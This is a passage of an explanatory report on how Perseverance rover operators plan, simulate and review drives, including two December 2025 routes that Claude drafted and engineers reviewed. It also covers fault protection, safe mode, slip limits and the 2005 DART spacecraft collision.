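There was a good case for keeping both modes in regular use. Missions had used master sequences for decades, including two and a half years on this rover. Hazelrig and colleagues rated the new system's open risk highest at the start of the rollout. Regular use of both modes would have kept people in practice with master sequences, so a team that found a serious flaw in the planner could have gone back to them the next day.

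Waldram argues that the drawbacks of a fallback mode would have outweighed its benefits. Everyone would have needed training in both modes, with special procedures for switching between them. The ground software would have had to support both, and planning would have taken longer. Operators might also have applied the habits of one mode when writing commands for the other, and those errors could have made the rover less safe in routine operation.

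The group therefore required only that each job work under the new system without unreasonably burdening operators, even if the result was clumsy, as it was with the sample-handling arm. Some colleagues had thought sampling was too complex and risky for the planner ever to handle. The mission attempted it on sol 942, about nine days after the changeover. That attempt and another on sol 947 failed, but the team kept using the planner and later collected samples with it.

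For the early weeks, the team drafted criteria for going back to the old mode. Many of them concerned the people more than the rover:

- A ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day if its causes looked like one-off problems.
- If several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, the team would reassess.
- By each Thursday, it would decide whether to trust the planner with Friday's three-sol plan.
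- A simulator problem that left a gap in checking commands could be a reason to go back, and so could an accumulation of awkward workarounds.
- The team would probably go back if the heating "so much as looks at us weirdly".

Writing these down in advance was valuable because people find it hard to abandon a new system after years of work on it. The heating rule was strict as written, but the mission kept using the planner despite heating problems on Mars. Waldram doesn't date those problems, so they may have come after the early weeks, by which time the team understood the planner better and had less reason to react to every oddity.

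The mission came to use the planner for all normal planning and master sequences for a few special situations. It returned to master sequences from November 8 to December 1, 2023, around solar conjunction, when the Sun blocks the link to Mars. This choice was understandable because the changeover had happened only five weeks earlier and nobody could have corrected the planner while the link was down. Software updates and planning while the rover is in safe mode also require master sequences. The developers say that the mission has never reverted, meaning that no anomaly has forced it to give up the planner for normal work.

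This compromise lets operators return to the old mode, but they still have to be trained in both modes, and they now get much less practice in the old one. They may need it after a fault has put the rover into safe mode, when being out of practice is a particular problem, although the rover can at least wait while they check their work.

### Twenty-five incident reports

Between October 2023 and early 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of incidents, surprises and anomalies, 25 of which concerned the new system. Waldram counted as part of the new system anything that differed from the old way of working, including the planning tools and procedures on Earth. The team caught most of these problems on the ground, many before sending the commands, and none forced a return to the old mode.

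Six of the 25 reports involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to faulty heating data, one and a half to the planner's software, and one to a ground procedure. The halves apparently come from splitting one report between two causes.

New scripts produced the heating data, and people still had to review the output by hand and could miss mistakes. The planner had taken over heater timing, but it depended on tables that people prepared and checked. Engineers later made the ground software add a helper activity whenever a heated activity had less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The helper wakes the rover and starts the heating 20 minutes earlier. This uses some extra energy, but it makes the rover less likely to drop the activity because of a small delay.

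Moffi and colleagues reported 19 incidents after 204 planning cycles in November 2024, and Waldram reported 25 after 257, so the rate stayed at about one incident every ten or eleven cycles. The two counts are only a few months apart, which makes them a weak test of any trend. There is no matching count from the first year of master sequences on Perseverance, so the new system's 16% share of reports can't show whether it was more or less troublesome than the old one.

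All these figures come from JPL engineers who built, tested or introduced the planner and had good reason to present it as a success. But they do report its failures in some detail. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that faults in the planner were harder to recognise and fix than ordinary command errors, and that they left experienced operators with a "sense of helplessness". The strongest evidence in the planner's favour is that the mission kept using it when it could have used another mode. Chien's 2026 update, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols by December 2025.

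## Planning and checking each day's commands

Perseverance's On Board Planner can decide when a drive starts, but people still write the drive commands. They have one shift to do it, and they know the ground only from pictures. They can't correct the rover once it sets off, so they have to catch any mistakes before sending the commands.

During the rover's first year and a half, three rover planners worked a normal weekday shift alongside the engineers who planned its sampling. Two more could join on Fridays, when the team plans the whole weekend at once.

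### Where the rover is and why it stopped

The planners begin by reviewing what the rover has just done. According to NASA, a note-taker records each day's decisions so the next team knows what happened and why. Engineers who specialise in driving read the new telemetry and report on how the last drive went.

The planners need the rover's exact position, because its own estimate drifts as it moves. According to NASA, people on Earth work out where the rover is, and the new commands reset its position uncertainty to zero. If they place the rover two metres too far east, every waypoint and keep-out zone will be two metres off, and any simulation will start from the same wrong place. A rock that appears in one spot in the rover's pictures and another on the map is a sign of this error.

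Operators also need to know why the last drive ended. Perseverance's software records a named fault whenever it interrupts a drive, and some of these faults are normal. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) explains what each fault means.

| Fault | What happened | How planners can read it |
|---|---|---|
| CUTOFF_TIME | The drive reached its time limit | Normal, and the usual end of an AutoNav drive |
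| NO_PATH | AutoNav found no safe way forward | Usually normal, but people need to look at the ground ahead |
| TILT, SUSP or YAW | The rover's tilt, suspension angle or heading passed the limit for that drive | Unexpected: the ground or the rover's movement differed from the plan |
| VOSLIP_EXCESSIVE | The wheels slipped more than the plan allowed | Unexpected: the ground gave less grip than it seemed to offer |
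| UNRECOVERABLE | The driving software received inconsistent commands or results | Unexpected, and possibly unrelated to the ground |

By sol 562, the team had planned 169 drives. Of these, 148 succeeded, 15 ended with an unexpected fault, and the other six never began, for reasons unrelated to driving. The most common unexpected fault was UNRECOVERABLE, which occurred four times, and a known software bug had triggered it several times. If planners had blamed the terrain in those cases, they would have changed the route without fixing the bug.

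A fault also blocks later driving commands until another command clears it. If the new plan doesn't clear the fault, the next downlink will show a healthy rover that hasn't moved.

### Choosing the route

A group of rover planners works out routes weeks or even years ahead on a three-dimensional map made from orbit. The day's planners then adjust the next stretch using the rover's own pictures.

In 2022, Perseverance had to go through or around Séítah, an area full of sand ripples, to reach an ancient river delta. The direct route through the sand was 2.4 kilometres, and the northern route around it was nearly five. Planners expected the rover to drive four times more slowly through the sand, because they didn't yet know how well AutoNav would work there. At that speed, the direct route would have taken about twice as long. They chose the longer northern route, and the rover covered 5,063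 metres in 24 sols of driving.

Pictures from orbit can miss rocks that are large enough to block a rover. Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* reports that Perseverance drove 759 metres to cross 520 metres of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, because it had to avoid rocks that didn't appear in the orbital images. Such an omission shows up as a long detour or a drive that ends early with NO_PATH.

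Poor grip is also hard to predict from pictures. The planners had strong reason to trust the sand ripple that stopped the rover on sol 548, because the rover had crossed it at the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. Its old tracks were still visible, smooth and well defined, beside the churned-up new ones.

### Waypoints, zones and limits

Planners draw the drive in a program called MobSketch, which shows the rover's pictures and the orbital map together. They place waypoints and keep-out zones on the terrain, and can draw keep-in zones, areas that the rover's software must keep it inside. The program then writes the commands. A rover driver recalls in Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* that planners for Spirit and Opportunity typed many of these individually. Planners now specify a few details and review the commands the program produces.

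A keep-out zone that is too large can close the only gap between two hazards, and AutoNav will then stop because it can't find a path. If the zone is too small, the first sign of the mistake may be a tilt or slip fault when the rover is already on the bad ground.

The planners also choose a drive mode for each stretch, which determines whether the software may choose a path, reject theirs or do neither. If they choose UNGUARDED for ground they haven't seen properly, the rover will follow their path even when its own map shows a rock in the way.

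Every drive also has a time limit, so that the rover finishes the drive and its cleanup before the next observation or communication pass. Planners set each drive's limits on tilt, suspension angle and heading based on the terrain and the rover's behavior in simulation. They normally use the standard slip limit of 60%.

Limits that are too loose offer little protection, but limits that are too tight stop the rover on ground it could have crossed. On the second attempt to cross the sol 548 ripple, the rover stopped because its average slip had reached 78% over 1.5 metres. When it finally crossed, its slip peaked at the same figure. This suggests that the second attempt failed more because of the limit on average slip than because of the sand.

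### Running the drive on Earth first

The planners test their commands in SSim (Surface Simulation), which runs the rover's real flight software on an ordinary computer. They give it the commands, a map of ground heights, the positions of the rover's joints and the settings stored on board. SSim produces the messages the rover would send and a record of how it would move.

Engineers need to simulate a drive with the rover's current stored settings, because an earlier plan may have changed one of them. If the simulation starts from the wrong settings, a drive that succeeds in it can still stop on Mars. Perseverance sends its settings to Earth as a compressed file of a few hundred kilobytes, which unpacks into several hundred thousand variables. Curiosity's engineers had to work out the equivalent settings from other telemetry, using scripts that were laborious to write and prone to error.

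Verma and colleagues report that the team ran about 60 simulations per planning day. Each took around 20 seconds, so planners can test a small change as soon as they make it. The same inputs always produce the same result, so if the simulated rover takes a different path, the planners know that their last edit caused it. Another program, RPyCheck, looks for errors in the commands without running them.

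Engineers also use SSim to test the flight software by feeding it random commands and looking for unexpected behavior. This has exposed tens of bugs serious enough to crash the software before the rover could encounter them on Mars.

### Review and uplink

On earlier Mars rovers, planners had to stop changing the route well before the end of the shift to leave time to adjust the commands by hand. With MobSketch, they can keep editing until the team locks the plan, so they can respond to a late discovery. Reviewers have less time to examine a last-minute change, but running the final version through SSim again takes very little time and reduces the risk that they miss an error.

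A drive that is safe on its own can still interfere with the rest of the plan. Robotics is one of five operations teams that report to the mission managers, and a drive that runs late could prevent another team from making its observation. Reviewers have to check the drive's time limit against every team's activities as well as the terrain.

Plans for several sols are the hardest to review. According to NASA, a three-sol plan has three times as many drive segments to write and evaluate as a one-sol plan, and planners can't know exactly where each autonomous drive will end. They have to allow for that uncertainty in the next sol's route and still finish in one planning day. Reviewers therefore have less time to check each segment, even though the rover will go longer without new instructions.

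After approving the plan, the team locks it and sends it through the Deep Space Network. Operators may not discover a transmission problem until the next downlink, when they see that the rover has done nothing or has run only some of the commands.

### The 411.7-metre drive

Good planning can let a rover drive much farther without driving faster. On June 19, 2025 (sol 1540), Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, 64 metres more than its previous record for one sol. The drive lasted about four hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), so the rover averaged about 94 metres an hour. That is close to AutoNav's usual speed, so the rover set the record by driving for longer. At that speed, the extra 64 metres took about 41 minutes.

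The planners gained the extra time by carefully choosing when the rover would start, stop and check its heading against the Sun. Maimone and colleagues explain that the planners included the local slope when calculating the stopping time, because it affected how the cameras tilted toward the Sun. The heading check doesn't work while the Sun is too high. If the rover had paused for the check too soon after noon, it would have had to wait for the Sun to sink, and a 41-minute wait would have cancelled out the whole gain over the old record.

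The planners also had unusually good information about the ground. Perseverance was heading north past tracks it had made on its way south a month earlier, on sols 1509 and 1510. An earlier crossing is better evidence than a picture from orbit because the rover has already driven on the surface, but it doesn't guarantee a safe return, as the ripple on sol 548 shows.

AutoNav chose nearly all of the path. The rover took a pair of pictures every five metres for the first third of the route and every metre after that, which gave the planners a detailed record of the ground for any future visit. JPL later turned about 300 pairs of pictures from the drive into a video.

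### Two routes drafted by Claude

In December 2025, JPL used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to draft routes for the Perseverance rover. Claude can analyse images and text and write computer code. Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10, following Claude's waypoints. The first-hand accounts come from JPL, which ran the demonstration, and Anthropic, which sells the model, so neither is neutral.

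Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* and JPL's announcement together describe the process.

1. JPL engineers collected data and lessons from years of driving rovers. They gave these to the model through Claude Code, a tool that programmers use to have Claude write and edit software.

2. Claude studied images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, along with slope data from digital elevation models, which are maps of ground height. It picked out bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.

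3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, then criticised its own waypoints and revised them.

4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

5. JPL ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. These included the rover's predicted positions, which helped the engineers look for hazards along the route.

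6. Engineers reviewed the route, changed parts of it and sent it to Mars.

Human planners could cover 246 metres with as few as three segments at their usual spacing, while Claude would need about 25 segments of ten metres each. Closely spaced waypoints keep the rover nearer to the planned line but give reviewers more points to check.

Anthropic describes the simulation used to check Claude's route as the one the team uses every day, and SSim routinely starts from several hundred thousand variables. The figure of 500,000 variables therefore reflects the rover's complexity more than any special scrutiny of Claude's work. Still, it was sensible to hold the AI's commands to the normal standard and to use a simulator that engineers already understood.

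### What people and AutoNav still decided

Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital images did. The rover planners therefore divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

This detail conflicts with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's version is probably more accurate here because it is more specific and explains why the route needed changing.

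Claude drafted most of the route, but people planned the beginning, corrected the draft and decided to send it. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that human drivers planned the opening stretch on December 10, using pictures of the surface ahead. JPL's description of the route as created without human route planners is therefore inaccurate for that stretch.

AutoNav then chose the detailed path. NASA's map shows the line through Claude's waypoints, the path the rover actually took, and the keep-in zones around the route. AutoNav could choose paths only inside these zones. Whoever drew them decided how far the rover could depart from the planned line, but NASA doesn't state whether that was people or Claude.

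AutoNav compares about 1,700 possible paths before each manoeuvre, according to Clubic. Planners can replay these choices in a program called Caspian, which shows the paths AutoNav compared and why it selected one over the others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* demonstrates Caspian with the December 10 drive, which took two and a half hours at about 98 metres an hour, an ordinary speed for AutoNav.

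The title of Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* is misleading, because Claude finished its work before the rover moved and didn't steer it. AutoNav could have corrected for a poorly placed waypoint by driving around a rock that Claude had missed. The drives tested Claude, the reviewers and AutoNav together, so their success can't be credited to any one of them.

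### How much two drives can prove

JPL and Anthropic showed that an AI model can draft a route good enough to use after expert review. They did this on two drives, too few to calculate a useful failure rate.

About 88% of the ordinary drives that the team planned in the first 562 sols succeeded. At that rate, the chance of two successes in a row is about 77%, so the December result is what a team would expect from its normal planning. But even if one in three AI-planned drives failed, there would still be a 44% chance of the first two succeeding. JPL would need 29 successes in a row, on comparable ground, to be 95% confident that the failure rate for AI-planned drives was below 10%.

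The benefits are still predictions. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time and make drives more consistent, and that operators would spend less time on training. Neither Anthropic nor JPL reports how long people spent preparing data for the model or reviewing its work on these two drives, and a fair comparison would have to include both.

Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, also expects AI to help rovers drive a kilometre or more with less work for operators. At AutoNav's average speed, a kilometre takes almost 11 hours, more than twice as long as the record drive on sol 1540. Such a drive would therefore take several sols. AI could save planners much of the work of drafting a long route, but the rover would still need global localization to keep track of its position.

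There is little public evidence of what happened next. In August 2026, Clubic still described the AI route planner as a tool NASA was testing, and mentioned only the two December drives.

### Mistakes that simulation can miss

Simulation is very good at finding mistakes in commands because it runs them on real flight software, but it is less reliable at finding mistaken assumptions about Mars. If planners draw a route that looks safe on an inaccurate map, it will also look safe in a simulation that uses the same map.

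| Mistake | Can simulation reveal it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in the wrong order, or at odds with the rover's settings | Usually, if the settings are up to date | Automatic checks of the commands |
| A route over a steep slope that is on the map | Yes | A planner who inspects the map |
| A route over a rock that isn't on the map | No | Pictures from the ground, or AutoNav during the drive |
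| Loose sand on a gentle slope | Not from a height map alone | Recent slip measurements and a suitable slip limit |
| The wrong starting position | No, if the simulation uses it too | Another comparison of the rover's pictures with the map |

This weakness is the same whether a person or an AI drafts the route. It may be more serious for a route based only on orbital images, because images taken from the ground show smaller rocks and ripples. Checking 500,000 variables doesn't solve the problem if the rover's predicted tilt and position both depend on the same faulty map.

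Human review improved Claude's route because the engineers had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked. An obvious next step would be to give Claude those pictures too, which would probably improve its drafts but take away some of the reviewers' advantage. JPL could preserve that advantage by having someone assess the ground from the pictures before looking at Claude's route.

### Reviewing drafts that are usually good

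Research on other kinds of automation suggests that reviewers may become less critical after months of good drafts, but the December drives can't show whether they will. "Only minor changes" could mean that the route was excellent or that the reviewers missed something. The reviewers also knew that this first attempt would attract attention, so they had good reason to be careful, and they might be less careful by the fiftieth review.

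There is a good case for letting AI write the drafts. Twenty-five people left Perseverance's robotics team between September 2024 and December 2025, and budget cuts meant JPL replaced only 40% of them. A planner who spends most of the shift drawing waypoints may have little time left to check them. If Claude does halve the planning time, the team could use the time saved to check plans more carefully.

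But Anthropic expects operators to use that time for more drives, more data and more analysis. More worryingly, it also counts reduced training as a benefit. A new rover planner normally trains half-time for about a year before certification. Planners need what they learn to recognise bad routes as well as to draw good ones, and they learn the terrain partly by drawing routes themselves. The mission could safely reduce their training only if it found another way to teach them to find errors. It could test a new method by planting known mistakes in practice drafts and counting how many the planners find.

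Perseverance's operators already have some experience reviewing commands drafted by software. A program called ArmSketch works out the order of the robotic arm's tasks, plans movements between them that avoid collisions and writes the commands. Planners approve the arm's positions and can change the details. By sol 562, ArmSketch had generated 233 of the mission's 300 arm sequences.

ArmSketch is easier to review than Claude because it fills in templates written by engineers and follows fixed rules, whereas a language model can produce a different route from the same data. But planners generally don't use ArmSketch to investigate faults, recover from them or carry out one-time activities. The same restriction would make sense for AI-drafted drives. Planners would stay in practice by writing commands themselves in unfamiliar situations, where a draft based on past drives is most likely to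 be wrong.

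## Making the robot stop and wait for instructions

A distant robot must be able to stop itself, because people learn about a fault too late to stop it. If a Mars rover's wheels begin to dig in at noon, its operators may not find out until an evening relay pass, and their reply usually has to wait for the next morning's plan. The rover has to detect the problem, stop, and wait in a condition where nothing gets worse.

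NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for the agency's engineers, divides responsibility for handling faults between machines and people according to how quickly a fault causes harm. People on the ground may handle a fault on an aircraft flying over Earth if it takes more than 30 to 60 seconds to become critical, but the signal delay rules this out for an aircraft on another planet.

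Engineers often plan for a spacecraft to wait weeks for instructions. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), which draws on missions such as Voyager and Cassini, calls for an automatic response to any fault that requires action within two weeks or that operators can't practically handle. The response should leave the spacecraft safe and able to receive commands, typically for two weeks. People then diagnose the failure and decide when to resume normal work.

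### Three layers of protection

Fault protection should interrupt no more work than it has to, so engineers build it in layers.

- **Limits on one activity.** A slip limit ends a drive, but the rover can still take pictures or measure the weather afterwards.
- **Responses that end the plan.** If the remaining commands would interfere with the response to a fault, the spacecraft cancels them. It shouldn't restart them on its own, since operators wrote them for a spacecraft without the fault.
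- **Safe mode.** The spacecraft gives up all ordinary work and waits for people.

JPL recommends trying the mildest response first. More severe responses need stronger evidence. For example, if one bad sensor could make a spacecraft switch permanently to backup hardware, two independent measurements should agree before it switches. A false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft.

The same guidance leaves some large gaps in fault protection to keep the software simple. It doesn't require this protection to catch operators' mistakes or design errors, and its minimum standard assumes that the spacecraft finishes responding to one fault before another occurs. Operators therefore can't treat fault protection as a substitute for checking their commands.

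### What safe mode keeps running

In safe mode, a spacecraft switches off its instruments and other non-essential equipment. It keeps its main computer, radio and essential heaters running, and a solar-powered spacecraft also turns its panels toward the Sun. NASA recommends safe mode as the default whenever engineers haven't prepared a specific response to a fault. This is sensible because nobody can list every possible failure in advance, but most failures leave a spacecraft able to wait and save power.

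When a spacecraft can't protect its hardware, receive commands and send data all at once, JPL prioritizes them in that order. Operators can try to repair a silent spacecraft that still receives commands, but they can only watch one that transmits and can't receive.

Contact often resumes at a very low data rate, because a weak but dependable signal carries little data. After one computer restart, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter initially transmitted at 40 bits per second in safe mode, according to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*. A ten-kilobyte status report would take over half an hour at that rate. Once operators had contact, they commanded a rate more than 10,000 times higher, which let them download the detailed records they needed to look for the cause of the restart.

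After a spacecraft enters safe mode, its operators decide when to bring it out. Juno, NASA's Jupiter orbiter, entered safe mode twice on April 4, 2025, and JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) reported its recovery five days later. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's computer reset itself four times in 2009. After each of the first three resets, operators resumed normal work within days. After the fourth, on August 26, they kept the orbiter in safe mode while they investigated. JPL's *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode* reports that they began sending preventive files on November 30. They gave up three months of observations, but four resets in six months were good evidence that restarting the orbiter wasn't solving the problem.

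Safe mode also depends on a computer that works well enough to enter it, which Spirit's memory fault prevented in 2004.

### Choosing the length of a command-loss timer

A spacecraft can be unable to receive commands even when everything else on it works. A command-loss timer covers this case by counting down and restarting whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software responds as it would to a possible fault in the spacecraft's own radio or pointing. It may switch to a backup receiver, try another antenna or turn the spacecraft toward Earth, and after each change it waits for a command.

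Engineers have to choose a time longer than any ordinary silence but short enough to leave time for a repair. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

- **Shortest safe setting:** Operators send commands every three days. If two transmissions in a row fail, the next one arrives nine days after the last success, so the timer must run for more than nine days.
- **Longest safe setting:** The spacecraft needs new course instructions within 30 days of its last command. It has four combinations of receiver and antenna and tries each for two days, which takes eight days. Operators want another seven days to prepare the instructions. That leaves 30 − 8 − 7 = 15 days for the timer.

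A 12-day timer would fit between these limits. But JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* explains that engineers stop sending commands at solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, because the Sun's hot gas could corrupt them. If that silence lasted 14 days, the timer would run out even though nothing was wrong. Operators could set it to 17 days beforehand, but a real radio fault could then take 17 + 8 + 7 = 32 days to resolve, which is two days too long. It would be better to send the course instructions before conjunction.

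This problem was harder for NASA's two STEREO spacecraft, which orbit the Sun, one ahead of Earth and one behind it. Planners expected one to spend about three and a half months behind the Sun without commands, and the other about two months. A timer long enough to avoid a false alarm during the longer passage would leave a real receiver fault uncorrected for more than 100 days.

### Slip limits on Summerland Trail

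A rover can repeatedly stop safely and still make little progress, as Perseverance did while climbing out of Jezero Crater. Four of its five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because it slipped too much while heading almost straight up steep, sandy slopes.

Perseverance then spent sols 1283 to 1305 on the slope called Summerland Trail, which planners had expected to be easy. Maimone and colleagues date this to September and October 2025, but their sol numbers correspond to 2024, and JPL's *Perseverance Drives Backward Up Jezero Crater's Rim* (2024) dates sol 1299 to October 15 of that year.

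The lower part of the slope rose at 15 to 20 degrees. Its loose dust and sand lay under a thin, brittle crust, so the ground looked firmer than it was. On several days the rover covered only half the distance it would have with better grip, and once it completed just 20% of its planned route, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024).

Planners could allow more slip, but AutoNav also has to predict how far the rover may slide. For each step of about a metre, it works out a box of ground where each wheel could end up and checks it for hazards. If the wheels slip more than predicted, they may end up on ground AutoNav hasn't checked.

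AutoNav predicts slip using a slip table, which gives the expected slip for each two-degree range of tilt. Engineers used measurements from Curiosity and Perseverance to make several tables, some more cautious than others. If half the measurements at one tilt were below 30% slip and 95% were below 65%, a cautious table would use a figure near 65%, and a less cautious one would use one near 30%.

The team first used these tables on Summerland Trail. Verma and colleagues explain that a table predicting more slip lets planners raise AutoNav's slip limit from 60% to as much as 80%. It also makes the boxes larger, so they are more likely to contain a rock and leave AutoNav with no safe path. Such a table therefore suits slippery slopes with few rocks, but not boulder fields.

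Even with higher limits, many drives ended in faults. On October 3, planners began testing other ways up:

- driving backwards, which can give the suspension better grip
- driving across the slope instead of straight up it
- keeping to the northern edge, where rocks showed through the soil

The planners also combined backward and cross-slope driving. Sliding sideways turned the rover off its planned heading, so they widened the heading limits on the stretches where they had chosen the path themselves. All three methods helped, but the northern edge helped most, probably because it had larger rocks near the surface. The rover eventually reached the top.

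Higher slip limits have a cost even when the rover doesn't get stuck, because its wheels turn much further for the same progress.

| Slip | Wheel travel needed to advance 10 metres |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 metres |
| 60% | 25 metres |
| 80% | 50 metres |
| 94% | 167 metres |

The last figure is close to the rover's slip at Midtoya, an area of bedrock that scientists wanted to reach. Slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees there, and the science team chose to go elsewhere. A higher slip limit would have kept the wheels turning without getting the rover much closer.

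### When stopping damages the brakes

A badly designed stop can damage the machine it is meant to protect. Perseverance's steering motors sometimes stalled against rocks, and the response to the stalls caused hard braking that led the team to suspend driving in early 2024.

This happened because Perseverance was designed to reduce electronics, with half as many circuits for operating brakes as Curiosity, so its wheel and steering brakes work in pairs. When one motor stalled, its brake couldn't close until the other motor in the pair had stopped. Until then, only the stalled motor's own electrical resistance held it. The strain of pushing against the rock turned the motor backwards, and the brake closed while the motor was still moving.

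The repair worked because the software responds differently to a high-current fault than to a stall fault. After a high-current fault, it keeps controlling the motor until the brake can close, so the engineers made that fault occur first.

That repair also led to the high-current faults on easy ground after the climb up Summerland Trail. The software no longer tracked a motor's position after releasing it, so it applied power at the wrong times when the motor next started. The mistimed power raised the current and triggered the new protection until the team restored the tracking.

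The paired brakes had caused another problem. On sol 1108, the software stopped controlling a steering motor before the brake had closed, and the motor turned about 100 degrees. Engineers measured closing times on the duplicate rover and increased the wait for the brakes to close from 110 to 250 milliseconds.

### How tight a limit should be

Loosening a limit wastes fewer sols on false stops but increases the risk of losing the rover, which would be far worse. NASA wants Perseverance to work for at least another decade, or about 3,550 sols. Loosening a limit to save one sol is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 3,550 chance of losing the rover. Counting the value of the samples on board makes the acceptable risk even lower.

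Nobody can calculate such small risks precisely, so the team separates limits that protect hardware from those that only protect the schedule. When operators choose a spot for the drill to grind, they allow for error in where the arm will place the drill. Their hardware checks cover 99.7% of the expected error. They reduced the coverage to 87% for checks where the worst result would be a false stop or a poorly ground patch of rock. This change and faster planning software cut the work from three planning cycles to two. Verma and colleagues report no false stops in the first six attempts, which is encouraging, but six attempts are too few to establish a rate.

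A dependable stop also lets a team attempt work on difficult rocks that would otherwise be too risky. On sol 1565, operators considered whether a small rock called Drakes Point might damage the drill if it moved. They decided that it could only cause a fault, and went ahead. The rock did slide and the arm stopped, but the drill had already exposed enough rock for scientists to study.

False stops can also show that a limit is set incorrectly. On sol 279, the arm halted while leaving its stowed position because a sideways force exceeded the limit by just one newton. The team raised the limit, but after two similar stops in 2024, engineers used records of earlier movements to work out how the rover's tilt and temperature affected the load. They then set special limits for the stowed position that still kept every part of the arm within its structural limits.

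JPL says engineers should be able to change such settings from Earth without writing new software. On Perseverance, who is involved and what evidence they need depend on what the limit protects.

| Setting | Who worked out the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slip table and slip limit for a drive | Route planners and rover planners | Slip measured on similar ground nearby |
| Steepest tilt that AutoNav may plan for | Rover planners, drive analysts and the software's developers | Thousands of simulated drives |
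| Time allowed for a brake to close | Robotics engineers | Measurements on the duplicate rover |
| Force on the arm as it leaves its stowed position | The arm team | Loads recorded on Mars, and the arm's structural limits |

Local measurements are enough to justify changing the slip limit for one drive, because planners can change it back the next day. Changing AutoNav's tilt limit affects every later autonomous drive, so it should involve a larger group and more testing. The check on sol 1347 was relaxed for only one drive, which was easier to defend than a permanent change would have been.

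### When the robot cannot stop

Waiting is safe only when the machine can stay where it is. A rover can stop on a slope, but a lander halfway through its descent can't. NASA describes how the right response changes as the available time shrinks.

| Phase | Time before most faults cause harm | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Coasting through space | Usually very long | Enter safe mode and wait for people |
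| Approaching another spacecraft from far away | Usually long | Let people on the ground diagnose the fault |
| Manoeuvring near the other spacecraft | Minutes | Withdraw to a safe distance automatically |
| Docking | Seconds | Restore control at once or separate |
| Entering an atmosphere and landing | Seconds to milliseconds | Switch to backup equipment and continue |

During a landing, essential equipment must be extremely reliable or have a backup that can take over immediately. Fault detection also has to tolerate rough but normal conditions. A gust of wind or the jolt of an opening parachute can look like a failure, and an unnecessary response could cause a crash.

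For critical events such as entering orbit, JPL reverses the usual priorities and puts completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's immediate safety. If a spacecraft entered safe mode instead of firing its engine to enter orbit, it might stay undamaged but fly past the planet. People can control the outcome only through choices they make before the event begins.

### DART's collision in 2005

NASA's DART spacecraft had time to withdraw from a dangerous approach, but nobody could order it to. DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) launched on April 15, 2005 to approach the MUBLCOM satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It is unrelated to the later DART mission that deliberately hit an asteroid.

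NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* states that DART could not receive or carry out commands from Earth. DART's designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. That was a weak reason, because an unused stop command doesn't make a spacecraft less autonomous. Six years earlier, Remote Agent ran Deep Space 1 by itself even though controllers could switch it off with a single command.

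DART completed its first eight hours as planned, although controllers noticed irregularities in its navigation. When it began its close approach, they saw that it was using far too much fuel. The collision happened less than 11 hours into the mission, after a chain of errors.

1. DART's estimated position differed too much from its measured position, so the navigation software reset itself. It restarted with a speed from a satellite-positioning receiver that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second.
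2. The software gave too much weight to its own estimates, so the error never settled. It reset about every three minutes, and DART wasted fuel correcting its course.
3. To start measuring distance with its close-range sensor, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than two metres.
4. The sensor continued to supply accurate directions. DART could therefore steer straight at MUBLCOM without knowing how far away it was.
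5. The collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of collision, those data put DART 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. It was actually moving toward the satellite at 1.5 metres per second.

Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM resumed operating after an automatic reset. DART then left because its software calculated that it was almost out of fuel, although about 30% remained. DART had met none of its 14 requirements for close manoeuvres.

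Testing could have prevented the accident. The team knew about the receiver's speed error but never installed the correction, and its simulator modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. Pressure to launch on time also kept the team from properly testing a late change to how the estimates were weighted. The head of the investigation said that following the advice of the project's own paid experts could have changed the outcome (Malik, 2006, *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*).

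A command link would probably have helped too, because controllers had seen the heavy fuel use and could have ordered DART to retreat while they investigated. It would have been much less useful in the final minutes. Controllers didn't know at the time that DART had hit anything, so they might not have recognised the danger soon enough to act.

Most of the published recommendations concern how NASA buys, staffs, tests and oversees such projects, but a few directly address those final minutes. Investigators wanted future spacecraft of this kind to have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also told engineers to study what happens when equipment gives poor data as well as when it fails completely, because DART's analysis had considered only complete failures. At 1.5 metres per second, DART would have been about 125 metres from MUBLCOM when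 its avoidance system activated. If an independent sensor had measured the real distance, DART could probably have turned away in time.

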